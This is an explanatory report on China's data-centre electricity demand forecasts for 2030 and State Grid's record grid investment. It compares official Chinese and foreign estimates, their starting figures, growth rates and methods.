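# State Grid Corporation of China: data-centre power forecasts and grid investment

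## State Grid and how data-centre electricity is measured

State Grid Corporation of China (State Grid) is the state-owned company that runs the power grid in most Chinese provinces. Its research institute forecasts electricity demand for the whole country. Data centres, which house the servers behind websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI), have become a large and disputed item in Chinese demand forecasts.

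In May 2026 the National Energy Administration (NEA), which plans and regulates energy in China, said that the country's computing centres would use 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, according to Liao (2026), *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy demand from AI*, expected Chinese data centres' annual use to rise by about 175 TWh, or 170%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies a total of roughly 280 TWh in 2030. The NEA's figure is nearly three times as large. State Grid plans to invest a record 4 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to China Policy's *State Grid plans record investment over the 15th 5-year plan period*.

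To judge whether State Grid's spending is a response to data centres, we need to know what the forecasts count, who makes them, and how much of China's electricity data centres use.

### The company and its territory

The State Council, China's cabinet, set up State Grid in 2002. Its sole owner is the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that holds the central government's companies, according to State Grid's annual report to bondholders, *公司债券年度报告（2025 年）* (2026). In October 2025 State Grid's general manager, Pang Xiaogang, became a deputy head of SASAC (Guo, 2025, *State Grid GM Is Named Deputy Head of China's SASAC*).

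State Grid's network reaches more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provinces, regions and municipalities, and the company sold 6.54 trillion kWh in 2025, according to its social responsibility report, *社会责任报告 2025* (2026). Those sales were about 63% of all the electricity China used. Its customers' combined demand peaked at 1,270 gigawatts (GW) in the summer of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's State Grid H1 fixed-asset investment tops 310 bln yuan* (2026).

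State Grid gets most of its money from delivering and selling power. Its total revenue in 2025 was 3.99 trillion yuan. The regulated grid business had revenue of 3.56 trillion yuan and costs of 3.42 trillion, before State Grid netted out dealings between its own units. The gross margin was only about 4% because much of what customers pay goes to the generators. State Grid also buys power on behalf of 52.5 million business customers. Volume matters with such a thin margin, so the company has an obvious stake in how much electricity China expects to use. It tells bondholders that a slower economy would slow growth in electricity demand and sales revenue, and that it plans further heavy capital spending, mainly on the domestic grid.

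China Southern Power Grid, the other main operator, covers Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Chen (2026) reported in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式* that its load reached a record 275 GW in late May 2026. That is a little over a fifth of State Grid's peak. Some local grids are independent of both companies. The Shanghai finance bureau's *电网企业名单*, an older official list of grid companies, includes Inner Mongolia Power among these.

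Some of the busiest data-centre regions lie outside State Grid's territory, so a national forecast is larger than the load State Grid itself will have to serve. Guangdong's 307 data centres used 18% more electricity in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Chen. In Guizhou, electricity consumption by internet data services rose 95% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The government steers new data centres towards eight national computing hubs. Wang (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*, reported that electricity use in the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, twice the pace of the hub around Beijing. The Inner Mongolia hub's main cluster, at Horinger, is on the western Inner Mongolian grid, which State Grid does not run.

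China's leadership sets national goals in five-year plans, the 15th of which covers 2026 to 2030. Government departments turn these goals into sector plans such as *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, which sets numerical 2030 targets for the power system. State Grid writes its own plan to match and ties it to budgets and internal appraisal, and SASAC grades the company every year, so its managers are accountable for missed targets.

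### Who makes the forecasts

The State Grid Energy Research Institute is directly under the company in State Grid's organisation chart, so its economists work for the firm that would build the lines needed to meet a high demand forecast. This is a reason to examine a forecast's starting figure and method before its headline number, but it is not evidence that the economists bias their forecasts.

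As regulator, the NEA can ask the grid companies for metered data, which foreign forecasters cannot do. In May 2026 it issued its first annual report on AI and energy, the source of the official figure of 170 TWh for 2025, according to Wang. The NEA also has a policy to promote. Its director, Wang Hongzhi, presented the 2030 forecast at a national meeting on bringing AI and energy together. A month later the NEA included computing power in a national energy plan for the first time, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*.

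The China Electricity Council has ties to State Grid that make it less neutral than it may appear. It is a non-profit industry association of more than 1,500 companies and organisations, including generators, grid companies and universities (Japan Electric Power Information Center, *Courtesy Visit from China Electricity Council*, 2025). Its president, Xin Baoan, is a former executive chairman of State Grid (Singapore International Energy Week, *Xin Baoan*), and he held both posts at once in 2021 (State Grid, *Xin Baoan attends and delivers speech at CEPSI 2021*, 2021). Liu Zhenya, an earlier chairman of the Council, had also run State Grid (Singapore International Energy Week, *Liu Zhenya*).

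CCTV.com's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重” 数字能源新型负荷爆发式增长* (2026) reported a senior Council official's September 2026 forecast of electricity use by computing in 2030. Its figures all match the NEA's May forecast: over 100 TWh added a year, 800 TWh in 2030, and about 6% of national use. It appears to be the same forecast repeated, so it should not count as a second estimate.

The Council does forecast total demand, which is metered monthly, and these forecasts give some idea of the error to expect. In April 2026 it expected national electricity use to grow 5% to 6% over the year (Qingshan, 2026, *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦*). By 30 October it expected 4% to 4.5% (Liu, 2026, *中电联：预计全年全社会用电量同比增长4%-4.5%*). The midpoints of those ranges differ by about 130 TWh, three-quarters of what all computing centres used in 2025.

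The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government research institute for the digital industry. Its expertise is in computing and telecoms equipment, and it may have an interest in the industry's growth. The IEA, an intergovernmental body in Paris, does not build power lines or meter electricity in China. It bases its forecast mainly on how many servers the industry expects to ship over the next few years.

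Commercial consultancies also publish estimates, and not all of them disagree with the Chinese bodies. Wood Mackenzie expects 774 TWh in 2030, close to the official number. Unless Wood Mackenzie relies heavily on the same Chinese data, its estimate makes it harder to attribute the high official forecast to institutional interest alone.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a data centre draws electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh). A 100 MW data centre running at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 TWh. A 1 GW data centre at full load all year uses 8.76 TWh.

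Real data centres use much less than that. Operators build ahead of their customers, which leaves some racks (the frames that hold servers) empty, and servers rarely draw their full rated power. Suppose that 60% of the racks in the 100 MW centre are full and their equipment draws 70% of its rating on average. The average load is then 42 MW, and annual consumption is 0.37 TWh.

The 60% figure is the minimum national average that the Chinese government set for the end of 2025 in its action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, published on its website. Under the same plan, cities that have filled less than half their rack space should not, as a rule, plan new clusters, which suggests that empty racks were common.

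National figures show the same gap between capacity and use. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and data centres' share of national power demand that year at 1.2%. That share is about 124 TWh, an average load of 14 GW, or 44% of capacity. The actual utilisation rate was somewhat higher because part of the 32 GW came into service during the year. Multiplying 32 GW by the 8,760 hours in a year would give 280 TWh, more than double Rystad's figure for consumption.

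A forecast in gigawatts can therefore mean very different amounts of electricity. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology told Eco-Business, for *Is China's energy system ready for the AI boom?*, that he expects Chinese data centres to need around 105 GW by 2030. That is 920 TWh a year if it is a constant draw, or about 410 TWh if it is installed capacity used at the rate Rystad's figures imply. The article equates the amount with more than half of Chinese household consumption in 2024, which was about 1,490 TWh, so only the 920 TWh reading fits.

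Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a data centre's overhead by dividing the electricity the whole site uses by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. If servers, storage and network gear take 100 units and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 50, the PUE is 1.5. The ideal is 1.0. China's average fell from 1.7 in 2016 to 1.48 in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *AI boom puts pressure on China's power grid* (2025), which means 13% less electricity for the same computing equipment. New large centres must reach 1.25, and those in the national hubs 1.2, according to Rystad Energy. Going from 1.48 to 1.2 would save a further 19%, but several forecasters expect demand to multiply, and a saving of that size cannot offset such growth. PUE also does not measure useful work, so a data centre can have a very good PUE even if its servers do nothing of value.

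### What a data-centre figure counts

A figure for computing equipment alone leaves out cooling and other overheads, which make up about a third of metered electricity at the average PUE of 1.48. The share varies widely between sites. The IEA estimates that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale centre, the kind that the largest cloud companies run, and over 30% in an inefficient one that a company runs for itself.

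Small sites that contain servers, such as a telephone company's equipment rooms or a cupboard in a hospital basement, are harder to classify. The Chinese term "computing centre" covers data centres and AI clusters, but sources differ on how small a site can be and still count, and the choice of cutoff can change a national total a great deal.

The Council's data show that internet data services had used just over 60 TWh so far in 2026, over 40% more than a year earlier, CCTV.com reported in mid-September. That implies about 43 TWh for the same months of 2025, and perhaps 60 to 75 TWh for all of 2025. The NEA's 2025 figure for computing centres is more than twice as high. Both figures may well be right. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that the narrower category, internet data services, sorts customers by line of business. It would include a company that sells data-centre services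 but leave out a bank's own server hall, which belongs under finance.

Cryptocurrency mining mainly complicates comparisons between countries. A widely quoted American series from 451 Research counts mining sites along with hyperscale and leased data centres, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025). The IEA divides data centres into hyperscale, enterprise and leased facilities, with no separate category for mining. China outlawed mining in 2021, so its official totals should contain little of it.

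Few sources count AI separately. The NEA reports 42 clusters with at least ten thousand AI chips each, but gives a single electricity total for computing centres of every kind. One exception is Rystad, which estimates that AI and other high-performance sites make up 39% of Chinese capacity in 2026, as reported in Energy Connects' *Rystad*. AI's share of the electricity could be higher or lower than its share of capacity. The IEA's global figures separate servers with specialised accelerator chips from conventional ones, which only approximates what people use the machines for.

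These differences already affect the estimates of current use:

| Source | Year | Electricity use | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | about 103 TWh, from its growth figures | hyperscale, enterprise and rented data centres, with cooling |
| Rystad Energy | 2025 | about 124 TWh, from its 1.2% share | data centres |
| NEA, in Liao | 2025 | 170 TWh | computing centres nationwide |
| China Electricity Council, in CCTV.com | 2025 | roughly 60 to 75 TWh, from 2026 growth | internet data services |

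The estimates in the first two rows are closer than they look. The IEA's forecast implies growth of about 18% a year, which would bring its 2024 figure to about 122 TWh in 2025, almost exactly Rystad's number. The NEA's starting figure is nearly 40% higher. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of about 100 to 200 TWh for 2025, which includes every estimate except the narrow one. The IEA itself describes current consumption as substantially uncertain.

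By any of these counts, data centres are still a small part of Chinese electricity demand. The country used 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to the NEA figures in S&P Global's report. Industry and construction used 64% of it, services 19% and households 15%. The NEA's figure for computing centres, 170 TWh, is 1.6% of the national total. National consumption grew by 5% that year, or about 490 TWh, which is nearly three times the computing centres' total use.

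## What State Grid and Chinese institutions forecast for 2030

The forecast of 800 TWh for computing centres in 2030 comes from the NEA, not State Grid. State Grid's institute appears to have published only one 2030 figure for data centres, which dates from 2021 and is half as large.

### State Grid's own forecasts

In May 2025 the State Grid Energy Research Institute forecast that China would use 13,300 TWh of electricity in 2030 and 21,800 TWh in 2060 (Zheng 2025, *Renewable energy supply to grow on robust economy, report says*). To reach the 2030 figure, demand would have to grow 5.1% a year from the 10,368 TWh used in 2025. Growth would then slow to an average of 1.7% a year until 2060. Feng Junshu, an analyst at the institute, drew on the report to argue for stronger long-distance lines, because by 2030 the northwest would have about 800 GW of renewable capacity and only 220 GW of local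 load.

Other forecasts of the national total are close to the institute's. Du Zhongming, head of the NEA's electricity department, said in June 2026 that demand would grow by about 600 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030 (Wang Yueyang, 2026, *“十五五”全国年均用电增量将达6000亿度左右*). Five years of that growth would bring consumption to 13,368 TWh. Another NEA official repeated the 600 TWh figure on 6 November and compared each year's increase to the electricity use of three Shanghais (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026, *算力等新兴产业带动！我国预计每年新增3个上海市的用电量*). Liao Hua and Wei Yiming of the Beijing Institute of Technology forecast nearly 14,000 TWh in *“十五五”时期我国能源发展展望* (2026), but they started from an estimate for 2025 that proved about 2% too high.

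Demand in 2026 is growing more slowly than in any of these forecasts. Liu reported the China Electricity Council's October forecast of 4% to 4.5% growth, an increase of 415 to 467 TWh. Demand would then have to grow about 5.3% a year for four years to reach the institute's 2030 figure.

The institute's recent work contains little about data centres. In its supply and demand report for 2025, the institute forecast national consumption of 10.3 trillion kWh. This was almost exactly right, though half the year had already passed when the institute made the forecast. Zheng's article on the report, *Power demand to rise steadily in '25* (2025), names two new sources of demand. 5G base stations could add over 30 TWh, and electric vehicle charging would use 102 TWh. The article gives no figure for data centres.

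China Daily's *China's tech firms ramp up green push* (2021) reports the institute's estimate that data centres used more than 200 TWh in 2020, or 2.7% of national consumption, and its forecast that they would use more than 400 TWh in 2030, or 3.7%. That implies growth of about 7% a year. In April 2025, Carbon Brief found newer government figures that also reached 400 TWh in 2030, but they started from 77 TWh in 2022, which implies growth of 23% a year. Because the two forecasts start from such different estimates of consumption, their agreement about 2030 does not confirm either one.

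The 2021 forecast's estimate for 2020 is higher than the NEA's for 2025, although data centres grew quickly in between. Either the institute counted many more sites, such as small server rooms, or its estimate was too high. Its forecast of total demand was certainly too low. Its figure of 400 TWh, or 3.7% of the total, implies national consumption of about 10,800 TWh in 2030, which China is on course to reach in 2026. This is only one forecast, but it doesn't support the suspicion that a grid company's economists always overestimate demand.

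### The official forecast

On 26 May 2026, Wang Hongzhi presented the official forecast that computing centres' electricity use would grow by more than 100 TWh a year, from 170 TWh in 2025 to 800 TWh in 2030, or about 6% of national consumption, Liao reported. Jia (2026) reported in *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* that Tan Hongjiang, a deputy head of the NEA's electricity department, gave the same numbers at a press conference on 30 October. The press accounts of both events give the forecast as a single number, without a range or an explanation of the method.

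The percentages are consistent with State Grid's forecast of total demand, since 800 TWh is 6.0% of 13,300 TWh. The phrase "more than 100 TWh a year" understates the growth needed to meet the forecast. Adding 100 TWh a year to 170 TWh gives only 670 TWh in 2030. Reaching 800 TWh takes an average increase of 126 TWh a year, which is 21% of the 600 TWh growth the NEA expects in total Chinese demand.

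To reach the forecast 800 TWh in 2030, computing centres' electricity use would have to grow by an average of 36% a year. At a steady 36%, they would use about 232 TWh in 2026, 316 in 2027, 430 in 2028 and 587 in 2029. The yearly increase would rise from 62 TWh in 2026 to 213 TWh in 2030, and almost 60% of the five-year increase would come in 2029 and 2030. Computing centres could therefore grow at this rate for two or three years and still miss the 2030 forecast by a wide margin.

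The NEA's main evidence is that electricity use by computing at the eight national computing hubs grew by an average of about 39.5% a year over three years, to 2.7 times its starting level. If electricity use at all Chinese computing centres grew that fast from 2025, it would reach about 900 TWh in 2030, so the official forecast assumes slightly slower growth.

But national growth was probably lower than growth in the hubs, which grow partly because policy steers construction towards them, and some of that growth would otherwise have gone to other regions. The increase from the government's figure of 77 TWh in 2022 to the NEA's 170 TWh in 2025 is about 30% a year, if the two figures count the same things, which is far from certain. If that rate is right, the forecast requires growth to speed up while the total gets much larger.

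The China Electricity Council was repeating the NEA's forecast by July 2026. *“十五五”电网投资将达5万亿以上，中电联详解推进算电协同* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Council's planning director, Zhang Lin, gave the same numbers in nearly identical words at the launch of its annual report. The Council has a statistics department that could produce a separate estimate, but it does not seem to have done so.

### Research institutes and consultancies

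In *人工智能发展下算力的电力需求测算方法研究* (2024), Yang Wantao and colleagues at the Energy Research Institute made a high forecast, expecting data centres to use between 800 and 1,500 TWh in 2030. The institute belongs to the research academy of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. The bottom of their range matches the forecast the NEA made two years later. This may be a coincidence, but the NEA is also under the NDRC.

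Yang and colleagues built their model from the amount and type of computing capacity, the energy efficiency of data centres and the performance of the equipment. A simplified calculation shows how such a model works and why its range is so wide. At the end of September 2026 China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity, according to Jia. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a petaflop needs equipment rated at 1.5 kW, that the equipment draws 70% of its rating on average, and that PUE is 1.3:

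- The equipment's total rating is 2.592 million petaflops × 1.5 kW, or 3.9 GW.
- The average load of the sites, with cooling, is 3.9 × 0.7 × 1.3, or about 3.5 GW.
- Over 8,760 hours, that comes to 31 TWh a year.

China's AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by about 37, and AI alone would use roughly 1,130 TWh of electricity if the equipment became no more efficient. If calculations per watt doubled every two years, AI would use about 280 TWh, a quarter as much, but nobody can check in advance how much chips will improve. It is also doubtful that capacity can keep growing by 146% a year for so long.

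CAICT's forecast is the most useful check on the NEA's because it uses its own starting figure. CAICT estimates that computing centres used 196 TWh in 2025 and expects them to use more than 700 TWh in 2030, according to Huayuan Securities (2026), in *算电协同*. Its 2025 figure is 15% higher than the NEA's, but its 2030 figure is about 100 TWh lower, so it implies growth of about 29% a year, compared with the NEA's 36%.

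Huayuan Securities presents CAICT's 700 TWh as an unconditional forecast, but Li Ziyan and Wang Peng, writing for the credit-rating agency Dagong in *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻* (2026), report that this figure, 5.3% of national consumption, assumes explosive growth in AI. The NEA's single forecast is therefore higher than CAICT's forecast for an AI boom. CAICT also estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which gives operators a strong reason to buy more efficient equipment and leave less of it idle.

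Among foreign forecasts, Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* is the closest to the NEA's. It forecasts that consumption will quadruple by 2030, to 6% of the national total, and that data centres' share will reach 17% by 2060. Quadrupling to 774 TWh implies a starting figure of about 194 TWh, almost the same as CAICT's. Wood Mackenzie may have taken its starting point from Chinese data and made its own assumptions about growth, in which case its forecast is only partly independent.

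| Forecaster | Date | Starting figure | 2030 forecast | Share of national use in 2030 | Growth per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid Energy Research Institute | reported 2021 | over 200 TWh (2020) | over 400 TWh | 3.7% | 7% | data centres |
| Energy Research Institute | 2024 | – | 800 to 1,500 TWh | 6% to 11%, if the total is 13,300 TWh | – | data centres |
| NEA | May and October 2026 | 170 TWh (2025) | 800 TWh | about 6% | 36% | computing centres nationwide |
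| CAICT | reported 2026 | 196 TWh (2025) | over 700 TWh | 5.3% | 29% | computing centres, if AI grows explosively |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2026 | about 194 TWh, from "quadruple" | 774 TWh | 6% | about 32% | data centres |

The forecasts made in 2026 agree closely on China's total electricity demand in 2030. Dividing each body's data-centre figure by the share of national demand it represents gives a total of 12,900 to 13,300 TWh. Even Rystad Energy, which expects only 289 TWh from data centres based on announced projects, implies a total of about 12,600 TWh. The main disagreement is therefore over data-centre demand, which a forecaster could get badly wrong even with an accurate national total.

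### The case for 800 TWh

The first evidence for the official view is metered consumption. Internet data services, the narrower category in the electricity statistics, used 44.0% more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to People's Daily's *上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3% 三个视角看电力供需新变化* (2026). Their use over those six months was 49.4 TWh, nearly as much as in all of 2024, Zhu (2026) reported in *新动能用电快速增长，中电联预计今年新增发电装机达4亿千瓦*. If electricity use by all computing centres grew by 44% in 2026, it would reach about 245 TWh, a little more than the 232 TWh that steady growth to 800 TWh requires. Jiang Debin, a statistics official at the Council, said that such new businesses were moving from a marginal to a core part of demand growth.

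Their second argument is that AI needs a different kind of data centre. Wang Hongzhi told the May meeting that clusters were getting larger and that their loads were dense, fast-growing and concentrated in a few places. According to Li and Wang, a conventional rack draws 5 to 10 kW, while new ones draw 30 to 100 kW or more. Use of Chinese AI models has also grown, from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures cited by Zhu. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.

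By October 2026, the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia had signed contracts for 109 computing-centre projects with more than 7 million racks, Jia reported. That is about half the number of standard racks in use across all of China at the end of 2025, which Li and Wang put at 13.73 million, though the two counts may define a rack differently.

Holders of this view also expect the state to ensure there is enough electricity. The government's 2026 work report and the 15th Five-Year Plan both include computing-power coordination, the policy of planning data centres and the power system together. Zhang Lin of the Council calls it the inevitable path to a competitive advantage in computing. The NEA wants enough supply in 2030 to leave a 10% margin at peak demand. If it succeeds, a general power shortage should not hold back computing. On this view, an extra 100 TWh or so a year is manageable in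 a country that already uses more than 10,000 TWh. The harder problem is that the computing is concentrated in the east while the best wind and solar resources are in the west.

The case is serious, and its strongest evidence is the 44% metered growth, which comes from electricity statistics and does not depend on a model of AI. But the base is small. Internet data services added about 15 TWh in the first half of 2026, 6% of the increase in national demand, while charging and battery-swapping for electric vehicles added about 29 TWh. In the official forecast, computing of all kinds accounts for 21% of the growth in national demand over five years, and more than a third of the growth in 2030 if computing grows at a steady rate.

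The contracts are weaker evidence, because a signed project may open late, at a fraction of its planned size, or never. Li and Wang favour coordination and accept that demand is surging, but they write that Chinese computing has long had both temporary shortages and idle capacity. Data centres also apply for grid connections sized for full racks at peak load and then draw much less, so adding up these requests would overstate future consumption, perhaps by a lot.

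Token counts are a poor guide to electricity use. Daily token use grew 1,400-fold in a little over two years, while the electricity use of internet data services roughly doubled. The comparison is loose because much of that electricity runs ordinary websites and cloud storage, but it is consistent with very large gains in the efficiency of AI models and chips. The NEA has not published the efficiency gains it assumes through 2030, so outsiders cannot tell whether 800 TWh is its central estimate or closer to CAICT's boom scenario.

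## Why the IEA and others forecast less

The IEA's forecast of about 280 TWh for Chinese data centres in 2030 dates from April 2025. The IEA barely changed its global forecast in 2026. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's summary of the update, shows worldwide data-centre consumption rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, compared with 945 TWh for 2030 in the earlier forecast. The summary has no new total for China, but with the world total almost unchanged, the IEA could have raised its Chinese figure substantially only by cutting its forecasts for other countries. Evans (2026) reported in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article, that the main scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 World Energy Outlook also changed little from the year before.

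The NEA expects China's computing centres to add 630 TWh of annual consumption between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add 465 TWh. Most of the gap comes from different expectations of growth, and some comes from different estimates of current use. Differences in scope cannot explain a gap that large.

### How the IEA builds its forecast

A model like the IEA's, which starts from projected server shipments, turns servers into electricity roughly as follows:

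annual electricity = number of servers × rated power × average share of that rating in use × PUE × 8,760 hours

Suppose companies install a million AI servers rated at 10 kW each, the servers draw 60% of their rating on average, and PUE is 1.3. The average load is 7.8 GW, and the servers and their cooling use 68 TWh a year. Half as many servers would use 34 TWh, so a forecaster who expects a chip shortage will almost inevitably forecast low electricity use.

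In the IEA's main forecast, the Base Case, worldwide electricity use grows 30% a year for servers with AI accelerator chips and 9% a year for conventional servers.

The IEA also ran three sensitivity cases, with global results for 2035. In the Lift-Off Case, companies adopt AI faster and supply bottlenecks ease, so consumption is about 45% above the Base Case, at more than 1,700 TWh. In the High Efficiency Case, hardware and software improve faster, and consumption is 970 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, slow adoption and local bottlenecks keep it at around 700 TWh. Adding Lift-Off's 45% to the Chinese figure for 2030 would give about 400 TWh. This estimate is crude, and probably too high because the cases have less time to diverge by 2030, yet it gets only halfway to the NEA's forecast.

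The IEA and the NEA differ much more on data centres than on China's total electricity demand. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* (February 2026) forecasts that China will add about 2,600 TWh of demand by 2030, or 520 TWh a year, while the NEA expects about 600 TWh a year. Data centres would account for about 6% of the growth in the IEA's forecast, compared with 21% in the NEA's.

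### The other low and middle forecasts

Rystad Energy's forecast of 289 TWh in 2030 is close to the IEA's, but Rystad calculated it by adding up the projects that companies had announced by April 2026. These would raise capacity from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to 60 GW in 2030 (Invezz, *China data center capacity to double by 2030 driven by AI, HPC*, April 2026). Rystad expects more capacity to follow, so 289 TWh is better read as a minimum than as a central estimate.

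BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had the lowest forecast. Its analyst Lv Jinghong told a Beijing conference in March 2025 that Chinese data centres would use 400 TWh in 2035, around four times as much as in 2024, according to Caixin Global. Steady growth to that level, 13% a year, would put them at about 210 TWh in 2030. Lv said the 400 TWh would be 3.2% of national consumption, which implies a total of 12,500 TWh in 2035. State Grid's institute expects China to pass that total before 2030, so the forecast now looks dated. In the same article, S&P Global estimated 140 TWh for 2024 and expected 20% annual growth, which would lead to about 420 TWh in 2030.

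Goldman Sachs's forecast was higher. Carbon Brief cites an early 2025 Bloomberg report in which the bank expected consumption to rise from 200 TWh to almost 600 TWh by the end of the decade. Wood Mackenzie's earlier forecast, in Flowers and Thompson's *Powering China’s data centres* (July 2025), was in the middle of the range at 479 TWh.

| Forecaster | Date | Starting figure | 2030 forecast | Growth per year | What it counts |
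|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, in Caixin Global | March 2025 | about 100 TWh (2024) | about 210 TWh, on the way to 400 TWh in 2035 | 13% | data centres |
| IEA Base Case | April 2025 | about 103 TWh (2024) | about 280 TWh | 18% | hyperscale, enterprise and rented data centres, with cooling |
| Rystad Energy | April 2026 | about 124 TWh (2025) | 289 TWh | 19% | data centres, announced projects only |
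| S&P Global, in Caixin Global | March 2025 | 140 TWh (2024) | about 420 TWh, from its growth rate | 20% | data centres |
| Wood Mackenzie, in Flowers and Thompson | July 2025, since replaced | – | 479 TWh | 17% | data centres |
| Goldman Sachs, in Carbon Brief | early 2025 | 200 TWh | almost 600 TWh | 20% to 25% | data centres |

### The starting point

The starting figures can be compared for 2025 by moving the 2024 estimates forward at each forecaster's own growth rate. This gives about 113 TWh for BloombergNEF, close to the IEA's 122 and Rystad's 124, and 168 for S&P Global, almost the same as the NEA's 170. CAICT's 196 TWh and Goldman's 200 TWh are higher still. The high and low figures do not divide neatly between Chinese and foreign sources, since two American firms, S&P Global and Goldman, are in the upper group.

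The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts Chinese consumption at 74.4 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. This is far below all the other estimates and close to the metered consumption of internet data services alone. Monthly data through October 2026 imply that this category used about 78 TWh in 2025, slightly more than the data available in September suggested.

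If 78 TWh is right, the rest of the disagreement concerns servers outside this category, such as those of banks, telephone companies, factories and government offices. The IEA's total leaves about 44 TWh for them, the NEA's 92 and CAICT's 118. Much of this electricity flows through the same meter as an office or a factory, so nobody measures it separately on a national scale and forecasters have to estimate it. The official Chinese counts also disagree. *Cover Story* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), an article for Caixin, reports that CAICT's series already stood at 82.4 TWh in 2019, while the government figure for 2022 was 77 TWh.

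The lower starting figures may miss many small sites. If so, the NEA is right about current consumption, and the IEA's forecast is too low by perhaps 100 TWh for that reason alone. But small server rooms are unlikely to grow 36% a year. The more of them a forecaster includes in the base, the faster the large AI sites must grow for the total to reach 800 TWh.

### The growth rate

The NEA's faster growth accounts for more of the gap between the 2030 forecasts of 280 and 800 TWh than its higher base does. Applying the IEA's 18% growth to the NEA's 170 TWh base gives about 390 TWh. On this calculation, the base accounts for the increase from 280 to 390 TWh, and growth accounts for the increase from 390 to 800 TWh, nearly four-fifths of the gap. The split depends on the order of the steps, because growth has a larger effect on a larger base. Applying the NEA's 36% growth to the IEA's 122 TWh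 base instead gives about 570 TWh, and growth then accounts for 57% of the gap.

Most forecasters outside the NEA expect growth of around 20% a year, including CAICT, a Chinese government institute. Zhao and colleagues report that CAICT's main forecast, outside its boom scenario, is 500 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 21% a year. That is only slightly faster than the IEA's forecast, even though CAICT starts from a higher figure than the NEA.

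Estimates of past growth differ too much to show which forecast is more plausible. Rystad calculates that consumption grew 38% a year over the past five years and expects the rate to halve. If Rystad is right about the past, the NEA is merely assuming that the trend will continue. CAICT's figures show growth of only 15.5% a year from 2019 to 2025, a rate that would have to more than double to meet the NEA's forecast.

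The best support for the high forecasts is that Wood Mackenzie, previously one of the lower forecasters, had raised its forecast for 2030 from 479 to 774 TWh by August 2026. Its forecast growth rate rose from 17% to about 32% a year, while its starting figure seems to have changed little. It attributes the growth to AI training, the steady load from people using AI models, and government support. However, it published the new figure about three months after the NEA's forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects new evidence and how much the official number.

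Company plans support the same conclusion. Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs told Energy Connects that one leading cloud company intends to increase its data-centre capacity tenfold by 2032. If the plan starts from 2025, capacity would grow 39% a year. However, this is only one company's goal, and it may not use all the capacity it builds.

### Can China build that much?

Computing centres would need an average load of 91 GW to use 800 TWh in a year. Rystad's 60 GW of capacity in 2030 would use 526 TWh even if every server ran at full power all year, which never happens. Rystad's forecast implies an average load of 33 GW, or 55% of capacity. At that utilisation, 800 TWh requires about 166 GW of capacity. To reach that, China would have to add 27 GW a year for five years, but Rystad expects it to add 8 GW in 2026.

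The 60 GW figure looks too low. Zhao and colleagues report that a large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, so companies had no need to announce in April 2026 what they will open in 2030. In Ulanqab alone, companies including Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 GW of projects, according to Rystad. The city's signed contracts covered more than 5 million racks when Zhao and colleagues wrote in June and more than 7 million by October. The NEA may also count many sites that Rystad leaves out. However, 166 GW is nearly three times 60 GW. New substations take three to five years to plan, approve and build, so a centre that needs one to open in 2030 has to be in the grid company's plans by 2027.

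Chip supply limits data-centre growth more than construction does. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. It thinks such bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment. American export controls have also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. If the IEA's forecast for the rest of the world and the NEA's for China are both right, China's share of the world's data-centre electricity use would rise from 25% in 2024 to about 54% in 2030, which would be surprising given that China has more difficulty buying chips than other countries do.

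There are two answers to this. First, China is clearly getting chips from somewhere, since its AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026. Second, less advanced chips generally need more electricity for the same calculation, so export controls could reduce the number of calculations while raising the electricity each one takes. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology told Zhao and colleagues that China can make up for its weakness in chips with a large supply of cheap green power. The second answer is partly convincing, but computing capacity grew much faster than electricity use over the year, which suggests that new Chinese equipment is becoming more efficient despite the controls.

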